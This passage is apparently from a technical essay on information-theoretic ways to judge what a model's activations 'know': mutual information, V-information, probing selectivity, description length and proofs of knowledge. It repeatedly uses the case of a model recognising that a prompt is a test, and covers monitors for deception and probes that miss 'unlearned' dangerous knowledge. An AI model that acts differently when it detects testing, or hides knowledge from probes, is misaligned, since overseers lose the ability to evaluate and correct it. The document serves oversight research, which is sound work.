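This argument needs a decoder, and the theorem shows only that an inverse exists, not that anyone can compute it. For recovering the prompt, though, the inverse can take surprisingly little computation. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm called SIPIT that recovers the prompt one token at a time. The representation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so once SIPIT has recovered the earlier tokens, it can try candidates for the next one until the network produces a matching representation. For a prompt of n tokens, this takes at most n times as many trials as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

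On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered 10 tokens in about nine minutes and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each step.

The time needed to recover the text depends heavily on the method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also worked with GPT-2 Small, but their search adjusts a continuous vector and converts it into a token only at the end. With their standard settings, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. A longer search that checked more candidates raised this to 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, their most accurate version took 30.6 seconds per token and SIPIT took 0.65. Mutual information is the same in both cases, although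 one decoder takes nearly fifty times as long. Most of Słowikowski and Majewski's errors were on common words such as "the" and "and", whose vectors lie close together.

Both methods need the weights and the representations at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to do it efficiently. Evidence so far suggests that it's hard for long texts. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze small networks and trained a decoder to rebuild 512-token inputs from the final vector, using about a day of computing on a modern graphics processor. The decoder got 5.0% of tokens right for a transformer trained to predict text and 4.7% for an untrained one. It got 33.5% right for a transformer trained to reproduce its own input, so the low scores weren't simply due to a weak decoder.

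Badger concludes that language models retain little information about their input. That reasonably describes what a decoder can recover on this budget, and he accepts that in practice different inputs get different vectors. His figures also show that limiting the decoder's budget doesn't automatically separate trained models from untrained ones, because the result depends on what we ask the decoder to extract.

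An overseer who wrote the prompt gains little by recovering it. They still have to work out the property from the text, which can be trivial (whether the prompt contains the word "test") or far beyond anyone's abilities (a remote digit of π). A trained model may have already done some of this work and put the result where a simple decoder can find it. This is why usable information counts only what a limited decoder can extract.

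### The claims that survive

So if the prompt settles a property, we learn nothing about a model from finding that its activations carry that information. This also affects claims that information is missing. If the prompt contains the information and the network is injective, the activations must contain it too. The failure of a strong probe, which looked in the previous section like decent evidence that the information was missing, is then only evidence that it's hard to extract.

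Mutual information becomes useful again when we measure it on outputs that discard most of the input. A "true" or "false" answer carries at most 1 bit, so it can't encode the whole text of a statement. If a trained model's answers are as accurate as the 90% verdicts in the earlier example, each carries about 0.53 bits about the truth, while an untrained network's answers would carry close to none. This distinguishes the two models, but only by their answers, and overseers often want to know about things that the answers don't reveal.

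Mutual information can also separate a trained model from an untrained one when the claim is about weights, because the definition from Deeb and Roger lets the fact itself vary. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the trained weights would have differed but the random initial weights would not, so the initial weights carry zero bits about the year.

Mutual information is less good at separating a model that has learned the year from one that has merely seen it in training. A single training step on a text that mentions 1948 can leave the weights very slightly different from what they would have been if the text had said 1949. An observer who knew the initial weights and the rest of the training data could in principle detect the difference, even if the model can't answer a question about the year. This is the same situation as the metal case. Deeb and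 Roger's definition of unlearning is therefore very strict, since the weights must not retain even a trace of this kind.

Mutual information is most useful for showing that a model never received some information. If the prompt is independent of the property, the data processing inequality implies that I(T; R) = 0 for every network, however capable. A developer can use this when designing a safety test. If the test prompts are a random sample of real user requests, and nothing else in the input differs, the model cannot tell whether it is being tested, and the developer can be sure of this without examining any activations.

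## Counting only the information that a limited decoder can extract

By Shannon's measure, someone who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages has a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher. Cryptographers therefore ask what an attacker with limited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to prediction in general. Its measure, V-information, counts only the information that a stated set of decoders can extract. Two networks' representations can therefore have the same mutual information with a property but different V-information about it.

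### Entropy for a limited decoder

Xu and colleagues call the set of allowed decoders a predictive family, V. Each decoder f in V takes a representation r, or no input at all (written ∅), and outputs a probability for each possible value of the property T. V could contain all linear classifiers, for example, or all neural networks of a given size. The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family can achieve, with or without the representation:

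H_V(T | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](t)]

H_V(T) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](t)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the decoders reach or come arbitrarily close to. V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

The family V has to meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a decoder in V ever outputs some set of probabilities, V must also contain a decoder that outputs those probabilities for every input and when there is no input. Linear classifiers meet the condition because setting their weights to zero leaves only the constant term. Without optional ignorance, a family might contain only decoders that rely heavily on one activation. If that activation had nothing to do with T, seeing the representation would make the predictions worse, and the information would be negative. The condition ensures that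 V-information is never negative and that it is zero when R and T are independent.

If V contains every possible function, the best decoder outputs the true probabilities and V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information equals R² (the share of variance that a linear regression explains) multiplied by the variance of the target. When T is a yes/no property, any reasonable family includes a decoder that always outputs the base rate, so H_V(T) = H(T). In that case, adding decoders to the family can raise V-information but never lower it, and mutual information is the upper limit.

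The arrow in I_V(R → T) indicates that the measure depends on direction. Modern cryptography is based on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to undo. If such functions exist and V contains only fast algorithms, the input gives plenty of usable information about the output, but the output gives little about the input.

### Two bits and whether they differ

Suppose a representation stores two independent fair bits, A and B, and the property T is whether they differ (their "exclusive or"). T has an entropy of 1 bit, and A and B together determine it, so I(T; A, B) = 1 bit.

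A linear decoder extracts none of this information. Logistic regression, for example, computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c, where a and b are the two bits written as −1 or +1, and gives "they differ" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The scores average c both in the two cases where the bits differ (c + w₁ − w₂ and c − w₁ + w₂) and in the two where they match (c + w₁ + w₂ and c − w₁ − w₂). The decoder therefore can't score the differing cases higher on average. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around their average never reduces the loss. The loss is lowest when w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, which gives every case a probability of one half and a loss of 1 bit. The V-information is 1 − 1 = 0.

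Suppose the next layer of the network keeps A and B and also outputs their product, AB. The product is −1 when the bits differ and +1 when they match, so a linear decoder can use the score −k·ab. Its loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ), which is about 0.01 bits for k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows, so the V-information is now 1 bit.

The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, which is 1 bit both before and after the layer. It fails for V-information, which rises from 0 to 1 bit because the layer does a computation that no linear decoder could do.

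Real networks rarely multiply activations in this way, but they can compute the exclusive-or of two bits without doing so. The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) describes a two-layer network whose first layer merges the two cases where the bits differ into a single point. With the bits written as 0 and 1, one unit can compute a + b and another max(0, a + b − 1). The first minus twice the second is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. There is some evidence that networks learn to do something similar without being trained to. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that linear directions for the exclusive-or of two input features are common in trained models. In the paper's own small network, reading the exclusive-or required much larger weights than reading one of the features, so a probe that penalises large weights would tend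 to favour the feature.

### Knowledge that comes from computing

Flint objected to mutual information partly because it can't increase while a computer turns its camera recordings into a model of its surroundings. V-information can increase, because a simple decoder that can't find the objects in a room from raw pixels may be able to find them from the computer's model, even if the recordings already determine where every object is. The same applies to a language model whose later layers work out that a program it has read contains a bug. Such an increase is close to what people usually mean by coming to know something by working it out.

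Xu and colleagues generated short videos of handwritten digits that move by deterministic rules, then tried to recover the order of the frames from how much each frame reveals about the others. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it can't be used to recover the order. Using V-information with an image-prediction network as the decoder family, they could recover the order as long as the frames were fewer than nine steps apart.

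*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. It argues that computation alone can create information in this sense, and that a model can learn more information than the process that generated its data contains.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, keep Shannon's definition rather than introduce a new quantity, and treat a probe's score as an underestimate of mutual information. They studied a speech model with 24 layers and found that a linear probe for words did best on the middle layers. Mutual information can't rise from one layer to the next, so they conclude that the middle layers made information about the words easier for a linear probe to read without restoring any that had been lost. Their estimates were higher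 when they trained the rest of the network as part of the probe.

A probe's score can be read as an estimate of mutual information or of V-information, and the number is the same either way. V-information seems the more useful reading for an overseer. If the prompt determines the property and the network is injective, we already know the mutual information, so reading the score as an estimate of it only tells us how far off the estimate is.

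V-information can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one, though. A linear decoder for 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so it can fit any yes/no labels on that many prompts unless the representations line up in some special way. If the whole collection is 1,000 statements, even an untrained network will usually carry a full bit of linearly usable information about which are true, because the decoder can in effect memorise the answers. The measure is informative only when the collection is much larger than what the decoder can memorise.

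### What a representation adds to a baseline

A probe that detects tests might be reading something as simple as the length of the prompt. With mutual information, we deal with this by conditioning on prompt length. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, do the same for V-information:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

where B is the baseline, meaning whatever we don't want to give the representation credit for.

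Researchers had usually trained one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, and subtracted the scores. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this penalises a representation for leaving out what the baseline already provides. For example, a representation might record a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Most words aren't, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the word alone, and the difference would be negative. Their method gives the baseline to both probes. One probe's input is the baseline and the representation side by side, and the other's is the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The difference between their losses on fresh examples estimates the conditional V-information.

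They tested this with linear probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of fixed word vectors followed by two layers that use context. With the word vectors as the baseline, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits about part of speech in the first context layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, which has twelve context layers, subtraction again suggested that later layers lose information about part of speech. Conditional probing showed that these layers mostly lose the information that the word itself supplies, while the information that context adds stays readable much deeper into the network. For sentiment and for names of people and places, conditioning made no difference.

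The paper is partly a reply to Pimentel and colleagues. Hewitt and colleagues note that giving each sentence a unique serial number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, and they conclude that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information.

In the exclusive-or example, suppose the baseline is the two bits, A and B, and the representation is their product, AB. Given the bits, the product adds no Shannon information about T, so I(T; AB | A, B) = 0, but it gives a linear decoder a full bit. It therefore makes sense to ask what a network's activations add to the whole prompt for a limited decoder, even though the mutual information they add is always zero.

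The size of a conditional gain still depends on how much there was to gain. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing the gain with a floor (what simple inputs already predict) and a ceiling (what the full input can predict). Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, each with a reported effect and a known sampling error. To weight the studies properly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ. Garg probed for the total weight, using the sampling errors as the baseline and R² to measure how well it was predicted. When he changed the data so that sampling error dominated, the gain from adding the representation fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the gap between floor and ceiling shrank from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation supplied about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the smaller gain does not show that the representation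 was worse.

Garg also re-examined four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and users' demographic traits. Some of these claims survive comparison with a floor that uses only the input text, but the text largely explains others. The floor has to come from a limited decoder, because an unlimited decoder could get everything from the text and no claim would survive.

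### Estimating either quantity from samples

So far we have treated these quantities as if we knew the true probabilities. In practice a researcher has a finite sample of prompts, and for mutual information this is a serious limitation. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that compute a lower bound from N samples and are correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, such a bound will almost never exceed

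2 ln N + 5

measured in nats, units of about 1.44 bits.

The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If a researcher draws N prompts and all of them are different, the source might have an enormous number of possible prompts or only a modest multiple of N², since repeats would be unlikely in either case. A method that is reliable for every distribution has to allow for the smaller source, whose entropy is only a little over 2 ln N, and mutual information can't exceed entropy.

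A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits of mutual information, and certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples. Estimates without a guarantee can do much better. In a test where the true value was 106.3 nats, six existing estimators gave between 4.9 and 62.0, while a method that McAllester and Stratos propose gave 104.2. Their method subtracts one estimated entropy from another. Either estimate can be too high, so the difference can be too high or too low.

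This limit matters for questions like how much of a long prompt the activations retain. It doesn't matter for the question of whether a prompt is a test, because a yes/no property never has more than 1 bit. That question is hard because a representation has so many possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives guarantees when both variables have a known, finite number of values, but the samples needed grow with the product of the two numbers. Keeping only the sign of each of 4,096 activations would still leave 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values. Researchers sometimes sort representations into cells and count the samples in each, but the resulting estimates can be wrong even when they agree closely between runs. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), estimates varied by about 0.15 bits between runs when samples were plentiful, and by only 0.025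 bits when they were so sparse that the standard correction for bias averaged 3.7 bits. None of the corrections the researchers tried made the sparse estimates reliable.

A probe avoids the counting because, once it is trained, its loss on fresh prompts is an average, and the error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If a probe never gives either answer a probability below 0.01, 10,000 fresh prompts are enough to estimate its true loss to within about 0.09 bits with 95% confidence, by a standard bound that McAllester and Stratos quote. No probe can have a lower true loss than the best decoder in its family, so when the base rate is known, this estimate gives a lower bound on both V-information and mutual information.

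Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee in both directions. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N samples differs from the true V-information by at most

4·C_N(V) + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

Here B limits the size of the log probabilities, and C_N(V), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise on N samples. C_N(V) typically shrinks like 1/√N for simple families but need not shrink for the family of all functions, so restricting the decoder also makes it possible to estimate the quantity.

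However, the guarantee can be very loose. Xu and colleagues work it out for linear regression with bounded inputs, targets and weights. If inputs and targets have length at most 1, 10,000 samples give a margin of error of about 0.3 nats with 90% confidence, although the V-information here can't exceed 0.5 nats. If the inputs can have length 10, the margin is over 6 nats. Activation vectors in large models often have large lengths, so in practice the guarantee shows mainly that the estimate improves with more data.

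The estimate is also biased, because Xu and colleagues choose the best decoder on a sample and then score it on the same sample, which makes the decoder look better than it is. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) gives the size of this effect in ordinary linear regression. With p fitted parameters and n samples, the estimated error variance is on average 1 − p/n times the true value, so 100 parameters and 1,000 samples understate it by 10%. With more parameters than samples, a linear decoder can appear to extract a full bit per label from random binary labels.

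Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Ordered V-information Growth*, report this upward bias even for shallow neural networks. They propose subtracting the same estimate computed on independent pairs, in which the representation is unrelated to the label. A family that can memorise everything would score 1 bit on both the real and the independent pairs, so the corrected value would be zero even if the representation contained the property. To avoid such underestimates, they repeat the calculation for a series of increasingly complex families and take the maximum.

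Hewitt and colleagues avoid the upward bias by scoring their probes on examples that weren't used to train them. The remaining error is then mostly downward, because a probe trained on limited data may perform worse than the best in its family. V-information is defined using the best decoder in the family, however many labelled examples it takes to find it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that depends on how much data the decoder has been trained on, and proves that under certain conditions it converges to V-information as the data grows.

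### Naming the decoder

V-information depends on the chosen family of decoders, which is the obvious objection to it. In the exclusive-or example, the same two bits provide 0 bits of V-information with logistic regression and 1 bit with a small neural network. Results can differ even between linear decoders. Suppose a decoder applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the bits, then assigns any probability to each side. It can separate the case where both bits are 0 from the other three. The answer is certain on that side, and on the other side the bits differ in two cases out of three, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits. This decoder therefore extracts 0.31 bits, while logistic regression extracts none. Researchers can thus support or deny the claim that a model knows something by choosing a larger or smaller family.

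Xu and colleagues reply that V-information makes its assumptions explicit "as a feature instead of a bug". Mutual information also assumes a family, the set of all functions, which is a strange assumption about anyone who has to read a model's activations in practice. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, one that researchers should choose for reasons outside the theory. On this view, the claim "the model knows that this is a test" is incomplete. A complete version might be that a linear classifier can extract 0.5 bits about whether a prompt is a test from the activations at layer 20, over a stated collection of prompts. Other researchers can check that claim, and an overseer can use it to learn what sort of monitor would work.

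Naming the decoder matters even more in a claim that information is missing. Xu and colleagues looked at methods that train a network to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a decoder that tries to predict it. On three standard datasets, the kind of decoder used in training could extract little about the attribute from the network's features, but other kinds could extract more. A developer who tests a model with only one type of probe could likewise be wrong to report that it has lost some dangerous knowledge.

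Some researchers compare two families of decoders. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tests whether a model's activations reveal, before it writes a recipe, which ingredients it will avoid. The researchers trained a linear probe and a small neural network at each of four layers to distinguish information that is absent from information that is present but not linearly readable. Always guessing the more common answer would be right 65% of the time. The model's own statements about what it avoids were right 87.8% of the time, more often than the probes. A low score from both probes would therefore have shown only that these two kinds of decoder couldn't find the information at those layers.

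## Which decoder should set the standard

If the choice of decoder determines whether a model counts as knowing something, we need a reason to choose one decoder over another. Most proposals limit the decoder's resources, such as its size, the number of labelled examples it learns from or its running time. Others derive the limit from the model, or estimate how well the decoder would have done without the model.

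### Limits on capacity

A powerful probe might do well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving the probe a second task with made-up answers. If the real task is to label each word's part of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. "Cat" might become an adverb and "run" a determiner. A probe can do well on the control task only by identifying the word and recalling its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

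On the first context layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task may therefore reflect the probe's own power. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on the real task but cut control accuracy to 80.6%. Dropout, which is often used to reduce overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

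Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first context layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may have done better on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

Pimentel and colleagues, who argued for using the best available probe, question why we should penalise memorisation at all. Learning a language involves memorising many words, so a probe that is bad at memorising is an odd tool for measuring linguistic knowledge. They also point out that the best possible "probe" for the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns a word's label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. The number of layers is also a poor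 measure of a probe's power, because a network with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if that layer is large enough.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a baseline and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But a low value can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It got 74.48% on randomly assigned labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that, because the labels are random, accuracy on them comes from the probe alone. A representation that identifies each word clearly also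 makes random labels easier to learn.

Control tasks work better as a check for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will make its answer correct when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. This rules out position as the explanation, but it doesn't establish how powerful a decoder should be.

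### Limits on data

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has a set of representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so Alice's total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

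She could send the probe's weights, in which case a larger or more intricate probe costs more. The online code avoids this. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained probe and the same training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels uncompressed, and both train the probe on it. She then uses the trained probe to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

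L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, half of them tests. With one representation, a probe needs 10 labels before its loss falls from 1 bit per label to 0.1, so the code takes 10 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits. With another representation, the probe needs 500 labels to reach the same loss, and the code takes 500 + 500 × 0.1 = 550 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, but transmitting the property takes about five times as many bits with the second representation.

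Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. On its fixed word vectors, their probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code was longer for the random labels (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). On the first context layer, the gap widened to 515 kilobits against 96. They also tested ten probe designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real labels for all ten.

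Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones. The researchers kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random ones. Probes labelled parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy on the random network and 97.8% on the trained one, but encoding the labels took 294 kilobits with the random network and 192 with the trained one. For phrase labels, the description lengths were 1,081 and 570 kilobits.

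In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell object that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows. They instead imagine an agent that starts with prior beliefs about how representations relate to labels and updates them on a set of N labelled examples, written d_N. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

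Each term on the right is the agent's average log loss on new examples, first without the representation and then with it. The quantity can be negative because the agent's predictions depend on its beliefs, which may not match how often each case actually occurs. Suppose T and R are independent fair coins, but the agent believes they are twice as likely to match as to differ. Without seeing R, its loss on T is 1 bit. After seeing R, it gives a match probability 2/3, and its average loss rises to about 1.09 bits. The information is then about −0.09 bits, because the agent wrongly treats R as evidence about T.

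Real representations gave a similar result. When Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to label grammatical relations from only a few examples, the large vectors from BERT and similar models made predictions worse because the probes overfitted them, while fastText vectors still helped. For parts of speech, random word vectors were at first much less useful than fastText, but the gap slowly narrowed as the number of examples grew. The two kinds of vector are equal by Shannon's measure, but the Bayesian measure shows how much faster a probe can learn from fastText.

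The number of labelled examples needed to train a decoder matters to an overseer who has only a few confirmed examples of, say, deception from which to build a monitor. It is weaker evidence of what the model knows. A researcher might need 100,000 labelled prompts to learn how a model represents being tested, even though the model's later layers already have weights suited to that representation.

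### The model's own next step

The limits so far measure how hard it is for an outside observer to extract the information. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) ask what the model itself could extract, and propose that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that receives the representation. At the last layer, that component is usually a linear map followed by a function that turns scores into probabilities, which justifies using a linear probe there. Elsewhere, the component may be an attention head, the part of a transformer that lets one position use information from others.

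An attention head uses two matrices, K and Q, to compute a score for each pair of positions i and j from their representations:

α_ij = (K rᵢ)ᵀ(Q rⱼ)

It then converts these scores into weights that determine how much one position draws on another. The researchers built a probe with the same structure but new matrices, and trained it to recover a sentence's syntax tree, a record of which word depends on which. The probe gives each possible tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights along its edges.

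The models they tested are now outdated. They estimated that English sentences carry 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's best layer, compared with 82% from RoBERTa and 89% from ALBERT. It did much worse on an untrained network with the same design as BERT. Forcing K and Q to be equal, as in a simpler kind of probe, lowered the best English result to 23 bits. A probe more restricted than the model's own components can therefore underestimate the information available to those components.

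The researchers also put the weights from BERT's actual attention heads into the same formula. None of the heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The heads might extract syntax jointly, but the experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses the information that its heads could extract.

It is also unclear how much of the model the decoder should copy. A property that the next attention head can't read might still be readable several layers later. The decoder could have the same architecture as the whole remaining network, but it would be extremely powerful if researchers could choose all its weights. If they have to keep the model's own weights, the question becomes what the model does with the information.

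### Limits on time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* limits the decoder's running time. Let X be a dataset, and consider every program P that can assign it a probability within T steps. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average length of the data after the program has compressed it. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average length of the compressed data. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time could describe, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

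Pseudorandom generators illustrate the difference from Shannon's measure. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from a random one. If the seed has k bits and the string has n, the string's Shannon entropy is at most k, because the seed determines the whole string. The paper proves that for observers limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), the string has almost n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, so it looks like noise to them and they can learn almost nothing from it.

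The researchers also measured the structure that simple computations create. They trained language models to predict the result of running a cellular automaton, a row of on/off cells that update by a fixed rule, for 48 steps. They compared three rules that are equally short to write down. The models quickly learned to predict the result of rule 15, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, which indicates high entropy and little epiplexity. They kept improving on rule 54 as training continued, which indicates a lot of learnable structure alongside some randomness.

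The easiest way to estimate epiplexity resembles the online code. Researchers train a network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The justification is partly heuristic. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data generated by another, usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simple method typically gives estimates several times larger, but the two generally agree about which datasets have more structure.

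Epiplexity describes a dataset and a time budget, so a claim about a model needs the conditional version, in which the program predicts T from R. A high value means that the decoder has to supply a long program of its own, so it isn't evidence that the model knows T. If a representation gives the answer plainly, a short program can read it and leave little uncertainty. The time budget is also hard to choose, because the theorem about pseudorandom strings describes what happens as the seed grows and doesn't give a number of steps for a network of a particular size.

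### Extracting a secret from a machine

In some cryptographic protocols, one party has to prove that it knows a secret without revealing it, so cryptographers need to define when a machine knows a secret. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1993) defines this using an extractor, an efficient algorithm that can run the machine as often as needed. The machine knows the secret if the extractor can output it by running the machine.

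The definition also relates the extractor's speed to how convincing the machine is. Let p be the probability that the machine convinces the party checking its proof, and let κ be a small allowance for succeeding without knowledge. Whenever p exceeds κ, the extractor must find the secret in an expected number of steps of at most

q/(p − κ)

where q is a polynomial in the length of the public input. Crucially, the same extractor has to work for every machine, so nobody can build a particular machine's secret into it.

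A standard identification protocol shows how to extract a secret that a machine never outputs. The machine holds a secret number x. It commits to a random number r, receives a challenge c, and replies with s = r + cx, modulo a large prime. Because r is random, one reply doesn't reveal x. But the extractor can restart the machine from the point just after it committed to r and send a different challenge, c′. The new reply is s′ = r + c′x, so x = (s − s′)/(c − c′). An overseer with a copy of a neural network can likewise rerun it from the same state with different inputs.

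Later definitions are stricter about efficiency. Halevi and Micali (1998), in *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, require that extracting the secret take time comparable to what the machine spends on its proof. Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, replaces the limit on expected running time with a limit that holds on every run. Halevi and Micali's requirement seems especially useful for neural networks, because if extracting an answer takes a million times as much computation as running the model, it is doubtful that the answer should be credited to the model.

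Cryptographic secrets are usually too long to guess, but an extractor that ignores the model and guesses whether a prompt is a test will be right half the time. It might also work out the answer from the prompt alone. So to apply the definition to a model, we have to compare how well the extractor does with and without the model.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar comparison in a different debate. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that how efficiently something can be computed is more than a practical matter, even once we know it is computable. One of its examples is the argument that a waterfall could count as playing chess, because it passes through so many states that someone could label them to match the steps of a chess program.

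Aaronson asks us to imagine using the waterfall to choose a chess move. We'd have to translate the position into a state of the waterfall, then translate a later state back into a move. If this takes about as much computation as choosing the move without the waterfall, then the chess computation happens in the translation and the waterfall contributes nothing to it.

The untrained network that carried a full bit about the truth of each statement fails this test, because anyone with the table its decoder needed could answer just as well without the network. A trained network passes if its activations let a limited decoder do better than it could from the prompt alone. Conditional V-information measures this improvement when the prompt is the baseline. Researchers face the same problem with alignment maps, which translate activations into the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, because a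 sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm itself.

Aaronson's argument assumes a user, so a philosopher who thinks that what a system computes doesn't depend on any observer may object that it doesn't matter how hard the translation is. An overseer has to use the activations, though, so the difficulty is relevant to their decision. A more practical problem is that a model can fail the test on easy questions. A decoder that can do arithmetic doesn't need a model's help to work out 2 + 2, but we wouldn't conclude that the model doesn't know the answer. Passing the test is good evidence that the model did some of the work, but failing it may only mean that the decoder didn't need help.

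### An encrypted note

Suppose a model reads notes that someone has encrypted with the same secret 256-bit key. Half the notes contain the answer "yes" and half contain "no". Each also contains random padding, so no two encrypted notes look alike. No fast algorithm can break the cipher without the key.

Three hypothetical models have the same architecture. The keyless model has never had the key. The keyholder has the key in its weights and will decrypt a note if prompted, but at the layer we examine, it has only the encrypted text. The decrypter has already worked out the answer by that layer and encodes it along a single direction. Most people would say that the decrypter knows what is in the note and the keyless model doesn't, while the keyholder can at least find out.

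This is whether each standard would attribute the answer to the model:

| Standard | Keyless model | Keyholder | Decrypter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small, selective probe | No | No | Yes |
| Limited labels, ordinary training | No | No | Yes |
| Limited labels, ideal Bayesian agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form of the next component | No | No | Yes |
| Form of all remaining layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
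| Best fast program, fixed key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge extractor | No | Yes | Yes |

Mutual information gives the keyless model full marks because, with a fixed key, the encrypted text determines the answer.

The two rows for limited labels differ because Bayesian mutual information takes into account the number of examples but not the computation needed to learn from them. An ideal agent whose prior includes the cipher can start by treating all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys as candidates. Each labelled note rules out about half of the remaining keys, so after roughly 270 notes the agent has almost certainly found the right one. No computer could carry out this calculation. A probe trained in the ordinary way would learn nothing from the same notes, so description lengths measured with such probes would lead to the sensible conclusion.

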